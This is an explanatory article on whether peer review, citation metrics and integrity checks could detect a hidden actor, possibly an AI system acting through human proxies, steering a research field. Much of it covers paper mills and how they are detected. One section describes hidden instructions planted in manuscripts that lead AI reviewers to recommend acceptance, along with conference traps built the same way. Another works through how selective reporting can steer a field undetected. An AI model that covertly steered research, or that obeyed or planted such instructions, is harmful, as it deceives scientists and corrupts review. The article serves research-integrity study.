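# Whether peer review and scientific reputation systems can detect a hidden actor steering a research field

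## What it means to steer a research field, and who might notice

Steering a research field means changing which questions, methods or conclusions its members favour. This can happen without any false papers. A hidden actor is a person, organisation or AI system that influences a field while concealing its role from the people who work in it. It might be a company with a product to defend, a state, a fraud business or, in future, an AI system working through human researchers. Such an actor needs proxies, which are the researchers, editors, reviewers or funders it works through. A proxy may be a real person or an invented one, and a real person may not know whom they are serving.

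Scientists mostly assume one another's good faith. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) attribute this to specialisation: nobody can check all the work they build on, so researchers trust colleagues and publishers to screen it, and universities and funders trust researchers to judge their peers. The checking that does happen takes place before a paper is published, in the years afterwards, and during hiring and promotion decisions.

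### How a paper reaches print

*Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions* (Skipper, 2021), by *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, describes how the journal handles a submitted manuscript. A staff editor with research experience first considers whether the work is new and whether the evidence supports the conclusions, while a support team checks ethics and conflicts of interest. The editor rejects papers that fall short and sends the rest to outside experts, typically two or three, chosen to cover different parts of the method and argument. The authors revise and the reviewers reread the paper, often more than once, before the editor decides whether to publish it.

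Reviewers only advise. Under the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) recommendations in *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, a medical journal need not send a manuscript out for review, or follow the reviewers' advice if it does. An editor may reject a paper even after accepting it if doubts arise about its integrity.

Reviewers seldom agree, which leaves editors a good deal of discretion. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, by Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, cites an average kappa of about 0.17 between reviewers of the same manuscript, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An editor who favors one line of work will often find some support for it in the reports. *Who are the gatekeepers of economics?* (2023) traces a long tradition in the sociology of science that treats editors as the main gatekeepers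 of knowledge because they shape where a discipline goes next by choosing papers.

Almost all of this happens out of sight. *Nature* will not confirm that it has received a paper. ICMJE tells reviewers to destroy their copies once they have reported, and tells editors not to publish reviews without permission from both reviewer and author. Few reviewers sign their names. Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that 5.6% do at one ecology journal that offers the choice. The secrecy protects unpublished ideas and frank criticism, but it also means that a researcher who wonders why one approach keeps getting published cannot look up who recommended it. The journal's staff usually can, since ICMJE asks journals to keep the submission, reviews and correspondence for every published paper for at least three years.

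### What happens after publication

Many objections to published papers now appear on PubPeer, a website where readers comment, often under pseudonyms. Comments must rest on facts, logic and information that anyone can verify. PubPeer rules out hearsay, and concedes in its guidance that this makes the site a poor place for whistleblowers with personal knowledge. The Brazilian research magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reports that the site also forbids outright allegations of misconduct. So a commenter can show that two papers share an image, but cannot report that a former colleague took instructions from a sponsor.

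An editor who accepts that something is wrong with a paper can publish a correction to fix errors in an otherwise reliable paper, an expression of concern to warn readers about a serious doubt the editor cannot yet settle, or a retraction to tell readers not to rely on the paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidelines many journals follow, recently widened its grounds for retraction. The grounds now include unverifiable authorship, fictitious authors, fraud by paper mills (businesses that mass-produce papers and sell authorship on them) and undisclosed involvement of AI, according to *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* on the news site Retraction Watch. The site's database holds more than 66,000 retractions.

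Outsiders flag a surprising share of problem papers. *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles* (2026) covers 800 papers, each with at least 100 citations, that journals retracted, removed or withdrawn between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 58% had drawn a critical comment on PubPeer beforehand; the analyst had expected 10 to 20%. Ten commenters with stable names or pseudonyms together made the first comment on 27% of the 800 papers. This does not prove that the comments caused the retractions, and a sample of retracted papers cannot show how many bad papers nobody flagged. Still, much of the scrutiny of prominent work seems to depend on a few people who choose their own targets and work from the published papers.

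### How scientists measure standing

A reputation system is the set of citations, journal rankings, academic posts and prizes that scientists use to decide whose work to trust and reward. Its basic unit is the citation, a reference in one paper to an earlier one. A scientist's citation count is the total across all their papers, so one famous paper can inflate it.

*An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*, a 2005 paper by the physicist Hirsch, proposed the h-index to get around that problem. A scientist has index *h* if *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each and the rest have no more than *h*. Someone whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations has an h-index of 4. Hirsch suggested, with wide margins of error, that 10 to 12 might be typical for tenure at a major American research university and 18 for a full professorship. He also saw that scientists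 could game the index by citing their own papers that sit just below the threshold.

Journals have a score too. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) defines the impact factor for 2025 as

impact factor = (citations in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024) ÷ (articles and reviews it published in 2023 and 2024)

Clarivate, which calculates the journal impact factor, now leaves out citations to and from retracted papers. The guide's worked example shows that this can change a small journal's score more than a large one's. A journal with ten articles and ten citations falls from 1.0 to 0.8 when it loses two citations, while a journal with 1,015 articles loses four of its 4,810 citations and stays at 4.7. ICMJE complains that universities and funders widely misuse the impact factor, a measure of journals, to judge individual researchers.

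Editorial posts differ in that they confer power as well as standing. *Interlocking editorship* (2011), a network analysis of economics journals, describes a seat on an editorial board as both an honour that reflects how peers rate a scholar and a share in deciding what the journal prints. A proxy who earns a seat through citations can then influence which other people's papers appear.

These measures help decide who gets promoted. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, examined 532 policies for promotion to full professor from 121 countries, weighting them by each country's number of researchers. About 92% of the policies used at least one quantitative measure of research output. About 62% counted publications, 43% considered whether the journals were indexed in recognised databases, 27% counted citations, and 69%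 considered awards. Committees that rely on such counts treat each citation or prize as an independent person's judgment, but a hidden actor with several proxies could supply some of those judgments itself.

Clarivate is one of the few organizations that see citations across thousands of journals. It can withhold a journal's impact factor if the journal's citation pattern looks abnormal. Retraction Watch (2025) counted 17 such cases in 2024, up from four the year before.

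### Fraud, sponsorship and ordinary influence

Steering by a hidden actor overlaps with ordinary scientific fraud, but either can occur without the other. A researcher who invents data to win a promotion publishes something false but may not care where the field goes. A paper mill needs to get its customers' papers accepted, on whatever subject journals will take. But a hidden actor might steer a field entirely with sound papers, by ensuring that some questions get studied and others do not.

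Open sponsors steer research without hiding it. When a drug company pays for a trial of its own product and the paper names it as the funder, readers can allow for the company's interest. To help keep sponsorship open, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) encourages editors to look at the contracts behind a study, and in January 2026 it revised its guidance on sponsor agreements and on how authors report their sources of support (ICMJE, 2026). With a hidden actor, those declarations are missing or false, or they are accurate but leave out what the money is for.

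Ordinary influence is harder to separate from steering, because individual scientists routinely shape their fields. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, measured this influence by studying what happens when an eminent scientist dies. From a pool of 12,935 elite academic life scientists, they took the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. For each paper that one of these stars had led in the last five years of life, they collected related papers and treated the set as a subfield. They found the related papers with a US National Library of Medicine search algorithm, which uses keywords, titles and abstracts but not citations or collaborations. They then compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 similar ones whose star was still alive.

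Their model estimates that after the death, the star's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers a year in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, while everybody else published 8.6% more. (The coefficients are −0.232 and 0.082, and the model multiplies expected output by *e* raised to the coefficient.) Within five years the rise had offset the fall. The new papers came mostly from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. These papers drew on different literature and were well cited. The number in the most-cited 1% rose by an estimated 38% or so, while the number of little-cited papers barely changed.

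Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had been blocking rivals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. The influx was larger where the star had been more eminent (about 13% for stars with above-median citations, against 4% for the others), and the economists infer that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. The paper also reports weaker evidence, only a correlation, that surviving collaborators keep newcomers out when they hold grant-panel or editorial positions. The findings come from the life sciences, where researchers cluster in small specialities, and may not apply to particle physics or mathematics.

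So a well-known scientist can change what a field works on without hiding anything or publishing anything false, and perhaps without trying to. A shift in what a field publishes is therefore poor evidence of a hidden actor, and it is also hard to see from inside the field. The average subfield in the study had about 76 papers when the star died, so an 8.6% rise amounts to a handful of papers spread over years. Azoulay and colleagues could detect it because they had thousands of subfields to compare and an exact date on which each star's influence ended, but someone looking for a hidden actor would normally have neither.

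### Three things an investigator could find

A false paper reports data or results that are not real. Much of the evidence is in the paper itself or in the raw data behind it, so a reader with no special access has some chance of finding it.

A false identity is either an invented scientist or a real scientist's name used by someone else. A paper published under a false identity may be good, so the evidence of deception is in employment records, email accounts and the memories of supposed colleagues.

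Concealed coordination or purpose means that several people's work serves a plan unknown to the rest of the field. Every paper may be sound and every author real. In that case, the evidence is contracts, payments and messages, or a pattern that appears only across many papers.

Succeeding at one of these does not mean succeeding at the others. Readers could expose forty fabricated papers one at a time and still believe that twenty dishonest people had acted separately. COPE's new guidelines address part of this problem by having journals record coordination once somebody has found it. According to Retraction Watch, they say that a journal retracting a batch of papers should state in each notice that the article belongs to a group affected by the same manipulation.

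### A field of 10,000 researchers

Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers and two rival methods, A and B. A hidden actor wants the field to settle on A and works through 20 proxies, who make up 0.2% of the field.

That share understates the proxies' potential influence, because scientific work is unevenly spread. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an estimate that about a tenth of reviewers write half of all reviews. If everyone in this field reviews and the same pattern holds, 20 proxies among the busiest 1,000 reviewers would write about 1% of the field's reviews, five times their share of its members. Holding a few editorships would increase their influence further.

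The 20 could be of four kinds, and later sections take these variants in turn.

| Variant | The papers | The people | What the field does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 publish fabricated papers | False | Real | That the results are invented, and that one actor is behind them |
| The 20 do not exist | True or false | Invented | That nobody stands behind the names, and who controls them |
| The 20 sign text that the actor wrote | True or false | Real, but not the writers | Who wrote the papers, and why |
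| The 20 are honest, and the actor merely funds them | Honest work | Real | Who chose them for funding, or for what purpose |

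## What peer reviewers can and cannot see in a manuscript

A reviewer usually has little to judge by except the manuscript's text, figures and references, and perhaps some data. Several experiments have measured how many faults reviewers find, mostly by sending them manuscripts with known faults.

### Errors planted in medical papers

In 1998, Godlee et al. inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who reported back commented on average on two of the eight. Ten percent found four or more and 16% found none, according to Porsdam Mann and colleagues.

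The trial mainly tested whether anonymity affects reviewing. Some reviewers saw the authors' names and others did not, some had to sign their reports, and one group did not know it was in a study. The groups found about the same number of weaknesses, so knowing who wrote the paper did not help reviewers find its flaws, though they had no particular reason to distrust these authors.

For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three test papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers between papers made little difference. Cochrane, which compiles medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and also found that training may improve error detection slightly.

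Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, where researchers had not assigned patients to treatments fairly. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors about a study's context.

Journals use several reviewers, which makes errors more likely to be caught. If each reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing a given error (2.58 out of 9) and they work independently, the chance that at least one of three notices it is 1 − 0.71³, or about 64%. The true average is probably lower, because reviewers tend to find the same easy errors. But an editor needs only one fatal error to reject a paper, so review can stop a bad paper without uncovering everything wrong with it.

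These trials used errors of method, and fabricated data need not contain any. Someone who invents a trial can invent a properly randomised one.

### Hoax papers

The journalist John Bohannon tested cruder faults on a much larger scale. For *Science*'s *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013), he wrote a program that generated hundreds of versions of one paper, each reporting that a molecule from some lichen slows the growth of some cancer cell. He invented the authors and their African institutes. He made the faults obvious. According to the first graph's caption, higher doses had a stronger effect, but the graph showed the same effect at every dose. The treated cells were exposed to alcohol, which kills cells, while the comparison cells were not.

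Bohannon sent one version to each of 304 open-access publishers, whose journals charge authors instead of readers. By the time he wrote up the results, 157 had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it; the rest had not decided or seemed to have shut down. About 60% of the decisions came with no sign of peer review. Only 36 submissions received any comments on the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway.

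The Scholarly Kitchen's *Open Access Sting Reveals Deception, Missed Opportunities* (2013) reported the main objection, that Bohannon had tested no subscription journals. His results therefore cannot show that open-access journals are worse than subscription journals. His overall acceptance rate of 62% also depends on which publishers he chose to test. Publishers on a librarian's list of suspected "predatory" operations accepted the paper 82% of the time, while those in a respected directory of open-access journals accepted it 45% of the time.

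So a bad paper can get into print somewhere, but it will do little to steer a field if few people read the journal. Some widely read journals did well. *PLOS ONE* queried the paper's ethics and then rejected it on scientific grounds within two weeks. The 16 overruled reports show a different failure, in which reviewers saw the problem and told the editors, who accepted the paper anyway.

James Lindsay, Helen Pluckrose and Peter Boghossian targeted better-regarded journals, in gender studies and neighbouring fields, with 20 papers they wrote in 2017 and 2018 under invented or borrowed names. By their own account, *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (Areo, 2018), journals had accepted seven and published four of the seven when the project ended. One of the four, on how dog owners behave in the parks of Portland, Oregon, rested on made-up inspections of nearly 10,000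 dogs. The journal that published it honoured it as one of twelve leading pieces in its field.

Critics dispute what the acceptances prove. Cole (2023), in *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair*, compared the papers with the hoaxers' later descriptions of them and found the papers much milder. For instance, the hoaxers told interviewers that the dog-park paper recommended training men like dogs, but the paper calls the idea purely metaphorical. Lagerspetz (2020), in *The Grievance Studies Affair Project*, found that manuscripts claiming to have empirical data did better, which suggests that the fabricated data helped as well as the ideas. Journals with higher impact factors were more likely to reject the papers. The project also had no comparison group, so it cannot show that other disciplines would have done better.

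Lagerspetz also noticed that the hoaxers learned quickly by following reviewers' advice, until it was hard to tell a hoax from a serious paper. Reviewers who didn't know the hoaxers' purpose taught them to write papers that served it, and could do the same for a hidden actor. Journals also sent the hoaxers four invitations to review other people's work. The hoaxers declined for ethical reasons, but a hidden actor's proxy could have accepted.

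Journalists, not reviewers, exposed the project. In July 2018 a Twitter account that ridicules poor scholarship drew attention to the dog-park paper. Journalists then looked for its author, "Helen Wilson", and her institute, and found no credible history of either. The journal asked her to prove her identity, *The Wall Street Journal* took up the story, and the hoaxers confessed. Lagerspetz takes this as evidence that the scientific community uncovers fraud in the long run, but that is too generous a reading for other cases. People became suspicious because the paper was ridiculous and then found that the author's name was false, and a dull paper by a real person would have lacked both clues.

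### When two committees judge the same paper

Hoaxes test whether reviewers stop bad papers. Reviewers also have to choose among competent papers, and a hidden actor with decent papers would compete at that stage. NeurIPS is a leading machine-learning conference that reviews full papers much as a journal does. In 2014 and 2021, its organisers measured how consistently reviewers make such choices by sending about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees.

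*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second experiment. The two committees disagreed on 23% of 882 papers. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The organisers later asked senior committee members about the disputed papers, and 48% of the answers were that the paper had been borderline. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

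Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, went back to the 2014 data and split each score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general harshness or leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so about half of the variation in scores was personal opinion once the organisers had corrected for harshness. Cortes and Lawrence also looked up the papers' citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among 680 rejected papers traced to later publication, better scores correlated with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones.

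This much noise helps a patient hidden actor. A paper that one 2021 committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other, so resubmitting is worthwhile, especially with many papers in circulation. Noise also gives cover to a proxy who reviews. Someone who regularly scores one method a point too low will look like just another reviewer with strong opinions, unless the organisers compare that person's scores across many papers. (Reviewers who secretly work together are a further problem.)

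But noise also offers some protection. Cortes and Lawrence point out that varied reviewer mistakes may be better than uniform ones, because they keep a conference from always rejecting the same type of paper. An actor who biased one standard that every reviewer applied would have more control over the field than one who had to win over reviewers with different tastes.

### Papers written by AI

A hidden actor once needed people to write its papers, but AI systems can now write some of them. In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with an experiment, runs it on a computer and writes the paper. The company submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. According to R&D World (2025), the workshop received 43 submissions, and reviewers knew that some might be AI-generated but not which ones.

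One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Sakana AI says this put it above 55% of the human-authored papers. The company had the organisers' permission for the test and withdrew the paper as planned. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), who describe the system in *Nature*, note that workshops set a substantially lower bar than the main conference. *AI Scientist Passes Workshop Review* points out that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard. The system dates from early 2025, so its weaknesses are a poor guide to what current AI can write.

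A more recent test covered only a journal's checks before peer review. Benjamin Skuse, a reporter for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, made two optics manuscripts with AI and gave them to the journal *IEEE Access*, whose editor had agreed to check them. For the first, he used free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to describe a study that nobody had done. One screening tool flagged 12 invented references and another could not verify 24. For the second, he used FARS, a system that ran real computations and wrote up the results. He deleted its notice of AI authorship and put his own name on the manuscript. The editor found no invented references this time, but said the journal would have rejected the paper for relying too heavily on preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed. She also noticed meaningless labels in the figures, which the screening tools had missed. The Taiwanese journalist 林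 (2026) gives this account in *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題*.

The editor knew this was a test and may have read more carefully than usual. Even so, the only faults she found in the second manuscript were in its presentation and choice of references. Its maker could fix these in an afternoon, and they did not show who had done the work or why.

Editors can learn more by talking to the authors. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, picked ten papers that were about to be rejected without review and invited their authors to discuss them. Authors of seven came. For three of those papers, they could not answer basic questions, such as what a symbol stood for or which part of the paper supported a claim in the abstract, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅* (2026). Shah rejected all ten. These papers were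 already weak, so the proportion does not apply to submissions in general. The method is promising for catching people who sign work they do not understand, but a proxy who is a capable scientist and believes in the work would pass easily.

### Reviews written by AI, and hidden instructions

Reviewers have started using language models too. The machine-learning conference ICML banned some of its reviewers from using them in 2026. To check compliance, Shah, who was in charge of scientific integrity there, and his team hid instructions in every submitted paper that would make an AI model include telltale phrases in its review. They caught hundreds of reviewers, and the conference rejected just under 500 papers, about 2% of submissions, for breaches of its policy on AI in reviewing (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, The Transmitter, 2026). The real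 number of AI-written reviews was presumably higher, because reviewers could remove the phrases by rewording the chatbot's text.

A language model may well find errors better than a tired human. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed, found deliberate mistakes in 7 of 13 short computer science papers. Better error detection would make false papers riskier to submit. But a model also reads text that people cannot see, so an author can hide an instruction in the file for any AI to recommend acceptance. A reviewer who uploads the file may then pass on a favourable report without knowing why it is favourable.

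*How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* describes 5,600 trials of hiding instructions to AI reviewers in older NeurIPS and ICLR manuscripts. ChatGPT followed the instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. The instructions could change both the tone of a review and its recommendation, and they worked better near the start of the document. An actor can therefore influence reviews without having influence over any reviewer. But the instructions stay in the file, and anyone who extracts the text can find them, even years later, so this is a poor method for someone who wants to remain hidden.

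NeurIPS used the same trick in 2026, when its rules forbade reviewers to upload papers to chatbots. The organisers' hidden text instructed a model to include stock phrases such as "The claims of the paper" in its review. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected that a trap built on suspicion damages the trust that reviewing needs. Auer sometimes converts papers to Word files, which made the prompts visible, and he initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted one. He changed his mind after he found prompts in a second paper and read a discussion on Reddit. He suspects that other reviewers made the same mistake and did not correct it. The organisers say they have told every reviewer who contacted them not to penalise individual papers. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey, who found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed,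 thinks the traps will filter out some bad reviews without solving the larger problems of peer review. Shah disagrees with the critics and says researchers gave the ICML version "overwhelming support".

### The argument from sound content

Suppose reviewers found every error and no hidden text could fool them. They would still have trouble with a hidden actor, for a reason that has nothing to do with their skill:

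1. Reviewers judge a manuscript by its content.
2. A hidden actor can steer a field with manuscripts whose content is sound.
3. A sound manuscript can have exactly the same content whether or not a hidden actor is behind it.
4. Therefore, reviewing manuscripts one at a time cannot reveal this kind of steering.

In the field of 10,000 researchers described earlier, each of the 20 proxies promoting method A runs two fair comparisons with method B, on different problems. A wins 20 of the 40 comparisons and B wins the other 20, but the proxies write up only the ones that A won. Every paper describes a real experiment correctly, and another laboratory that repeated it would get the same result. A reviewer would be right to recommend any of these papers. Yet the field now sees 20 wins for A and none for B, and the 20 results that would correct that impression are not in any manuscript.

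The first premise is a simplification, since many reviewers also see the authors' names. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a study of a computer science conference where reviewers who could see names favoured well-known authors (odds ratio 1.63), prestigious universities (1.58) and prestigious companies (2.10). If anything, this bias makes the problem worse, because it would benefit an actor whose proxies have good positions.

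The second premise depends on the state of the field. If A is worse than B on nearly every problem, fair comparisons will rarely favour it, and the actor will have to fabricate results or give up. Steering with sound papers is easiest where the evidence is mixed. It is also easy when the actor only wants to change which questions people study.

Reviewers and editors check for errors, but they also judge whether a paper is important. An editor who remembers years of submissions might notice that comparisons of A and B keep coming out the same way, or that papers on A are becoming more common without becoming more interesting.

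Judgments of importance could slow an actor down even if nobody detects anything, because an editor who is bored with A will reject papers on it. But the NeurIPS results suggest that these judgments are unreliable among competent papers, since they vary between reviewers and did not predict later citations. (Citations are an imperfect measure of importance, especially in a field that someone is steering.) Reviewers also get their sense of what matters partly from recent papers. After 20 published wins for A, the next paper on A will look more important than it would have before.

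Peer review is divided among too many people for most of them to see much of a field. NeurIPS 2021 had 708 area chairs, who oversee reviewers, for 9,122 submissions, or about 13 each. A journal editor sees more, but only what comes to that journal. If the 20 papers on A went to ten journals over two years, each editor would receive one a year. The seven papers that journals accepted from Lindsay, Pluckrose and Boghossian were likewise spread over seven journals. An editor who did see a run of results for A would have an obvious innocent explanation, that A works.

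Comparing papers helps when they share something that honest papers would not. When Auer had found a hidden prompt in only one manuscript, he blamed the authors. He worked out that the organisers were responsible only after he found prompts in another manuscript, and the organisers confirmed their role to reviewers who asked. Twenty sound papers written by different people in their own words would have no such feature in common. To find the bias in them, an editor would need to know about the 20 comparisons that the proxies never submitted.

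## Paper mills and the statistical traces they leave

Unlike the proxies' 20 sound papers, a paper mill's papers usually share features, because the business depends on producing many papers cheaply and getting them published quickly. Investigators have found mills by looking for those features in public records.

### How the trade works

Mills often invent the data in their papers. Some deal with journals directly, and others use brokers to find one that will take the paper. The people who buy authorship are researchers and doctors who need publications for a job or promotion. Richardson and colleagues cite a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, letting others write papers for them, or writing papers for others.

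Mills advertise openly. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected 18,710 advertisements by seven businesses in seven countries from the sellers' websites and Telegram channels. The median price was $788 for first authorship and $420 for fifth. At the median prices, a paper with five authors would bring in about $3,000. Some advertisements name the journal, while others promise only a rank, such as the top quarter of journals in Scopus, a large publication database.

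One Russian business realised that researchers were monitoring its website and added 17,763 fake contracts with titles adapted from published papers. The researchers could still identify the real contracts because the fake ones had a price of zero and no working purchase button.

Mills also need journals to accept the papers, and some pay editors to help. *BuyTheBy* cites a 2024 investigation in which a mill offered an editor $3,000 for each accepted paper. Other mills have taken complete control of once-legitimate journals, which Richardson and colleagues call hijacked journals. Retraction Watch's list of hijacked journals now has more than 400 entries.

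### Editors who accept too many bad papers

Richardson and colleagues (2025) looked for cooperating editors at *PLOS ONE*, which names the editor who handled each paper. The journal had published 276,956 articles since 2006 and retracted 702 of them. Any of its 18,329 editors might have accepted a few bad papers through bad luck, so the researchers calculated how likely each editor's record was to arise by chance.

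The researchers allowed for yearly changes in the retraction rate. If every article has the average chance of retraction for its year, the sum of those chances across an editor's articles is the editor's expected number of retractions. The Poisson binomial distribution then gives the probability of a count at least as high as the real one. Suppose an editor accepted 100 articles in years when the journal went on to retract 0.25% of what it published. The expected number of retractions is 0.25, and chance alone would produce two or more about 2.6% of the time and five or more about six times in a million.

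For a single editor, 2.6% looks suspicious. But with 18,329 editors, hundreds could have a record that unusual through luck. Richardson and colleagues corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the *m* editors from the smallest probability to the largest and finds the highest rank *k* at which

probability of the editor at rank *k* ≤ (*k* ÷ *m*) × 0.05

The test flags every editor up to that rank. On average, no more than about 5% of the flagged editors should be false alarms. It flagged 22 editors, so the cutoff was 22 ÷ 18,329 × 0.05, or 60 in a million. Of the two imaginary editors, only the one with five retractions would be flagged.

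The researchers ran the same test on articles with PubPeer comments and flagged 33 editors. They also looked for authors whose papers went to flagged editors unusually often. Altogether they identified 45 editors, 0.25% of the total, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles and 30.2% of those it retracted. By those figures, *PLOS ONE* retracted about 6% of the articles these editors handled and 0.2% of the rest. Twenty-five of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted. One group of editors, active from 2020 to 2023 in four countries, sent most of their own submissions to one another.

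The same method flagged 53 editors at ten journals published by Hindawi. Richardson and colleagues also applied it to conferences of the engineering society IEEE, treating each conference as one editor. For the conferences, they counted tortured phrases, which are clumsy rewordings of standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence. The test flagged 183 conferences, including every conference in at least seven series that had run for three years or more.

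A study quoted in For Better Science's *Schneider Shorts 1 May 2026* (2026) started from offers of authorship and identified 1,720 problematic papers in 286 IEEE conference proceedings. They made up as much as 23.5% of one conference. These findings make it hard to believe an IEEE spokesperson's earlier claim, in Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025), that the society's measures catch almost all substandard submissions.

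The editor test can show that a group behaves unusually, but not who organised it. Richardson and colleagues say they cannot tell which of their findings come from commercial mills and which from informal groups of academics trading favours. They also point out that *PLOS ONE* lets authors recommend editors, so an author can get a preferred editor for innocent reasons.

The test also depends on publishers releasing data. Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at PLOS, told Retraction Watch that the researchers chose *PLOS ONE* partly because it names its editors and allows bulk access to its articles. She added that other publishers have the same problems. Wiley, which bought Hindawi, no longer offers the public the files the researchers used. Even at *PLOS ONE*, the researchers could reliably identify only 8.8% of authors, because the rest had no ORCID, an identifier that distinguishes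 researchers with the same name.

### Shared images and shared text

If two papers about different experiments contain the same photograph of cells, at least one of them misreports its experiment. Richardson and colleagues gathered reports of such duplicates from PubPeer and linked every pair of papers that shared an image. They dropped groups of fewer than 30 connected papers and spot-checked the links in the rest. This left 2,213 papers joined by 4,188 links, in 20 groups, the largest with 622 papers. They then used a clustering method to divide the groups into modules of closely linked papers.

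If a mill makes papers in batches from one stock of images, the papers in a module should appear at about the same time and with the same few publishers. The researchers measured this with Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of the module's papers that appeared in year *i*. Ten papers from a single year have an entropy of 0, and ten papers from ten different years have an entropy of about 3.3. For nearly every module, the papers were far more concentrated in time than chance would allow, and a similar calculation gave the same result for publishers. This fits the idea of batches, although it does not identify who made them. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the 2,213 papers.

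Journals now retract papers in batches too. In 2023, most retractions came in groups of more than ten, for the first time since IEEE's mass retractions around 2010. Wiley has retracted more than 11,300 Hindawi papers and closed 19 journals. Retraction Watch's *Ceramics journal pulls dozens of papers flagged for integrity concerns* (2026) counts 56 retractions at *Ceramics International* by August 2026, for reasons including overlapping images and suspicious authorship changes.

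Mills also reuse text, often by changing the gene or the disease in a standard template. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted mill papers and a similar number of papers they presumed genuine. The model flagged 9.87% of 2.6 million cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024, and more than 10% of the 2022 papers in journals ranked in the top tenth by impact factor.

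Many of those papers are probably genuine. In tests, the model recognised 87% of mill papers and wrongly flagged between 1% and 4% of genuine ones. If 100 papers in every 1,000 came from mills, then at the 4% error rate the model would flag 87 mill papers and 36 of the 900 genuine ones, so about 30% of its flags would be wrong, as Scancar and colleagues acknowledge. The true error rate may be higher, because the "genuine" papers in the tests came mostly from elite journals and Nordic institutions and may have been unusually easy to tell from mill papers. Three journals already use the model to screen cancer submissions, but people make the final decisions. The journals do not tell authors about a flag, because that would help mills change their templates.

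### A broker that changes journals

Indexes such as Scopus and Clarivate's Web of Science can drop a journal that publishes poor work. This hurts mills because many universities give credit only for papers in indexed journals. Richardson and colleagues studied how one broker, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), responded to such removals. ARDA's website lists the journals in which it guarantees publication. Using the Internet Archive's old copies of the site, the researchers found that the list grew from 14 journals to 86 between 2018 and 2024.

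Scopus later dropped 13 (33.3%) of the 39 Scopus journals on ARDA's list in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all its active journals. ARDA responded in May 2021 by removing a group of journals that Scopus had dropped and then adding new ones. It offered 188 journals in total over the period, 17 of which may have been hijacked. Many of the papers had nothing to do with the journal's subject, such as an article about roasting hazelnuts in a journal on HIV/AIDS care.

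Removing a journal does little to hinder a broker if other journals can take its place. Scopus and Web of Science each drop about a hundred journals a year, roughly a tenth of the number of journals that publish suspected mill papers. The indexes can also be slow to act. Clarivate put the journal *Bioengineered* on hold in 2024 and removed it from Web of Science in May 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026). The publisher, Taylor & Francis, stopped taking new submissions that July and was still retracting the journal's old papers in October 2026.

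### How fast the fraud is growing

Richardson and colleagues combined several experts' lists into a collection of 32,786 suspected mill papers and estimated that the annual number doubled every 1.5 years. The annual number of retracted papers doubled every 3.3 years, papers with PubPeer comments every 3.6 years, and scientific papers as a whole every 15 years. At these rates, the annual number of suspected mill papers grows sixteenfold in six years, while the annual number of all scientific papers grows by about a third.

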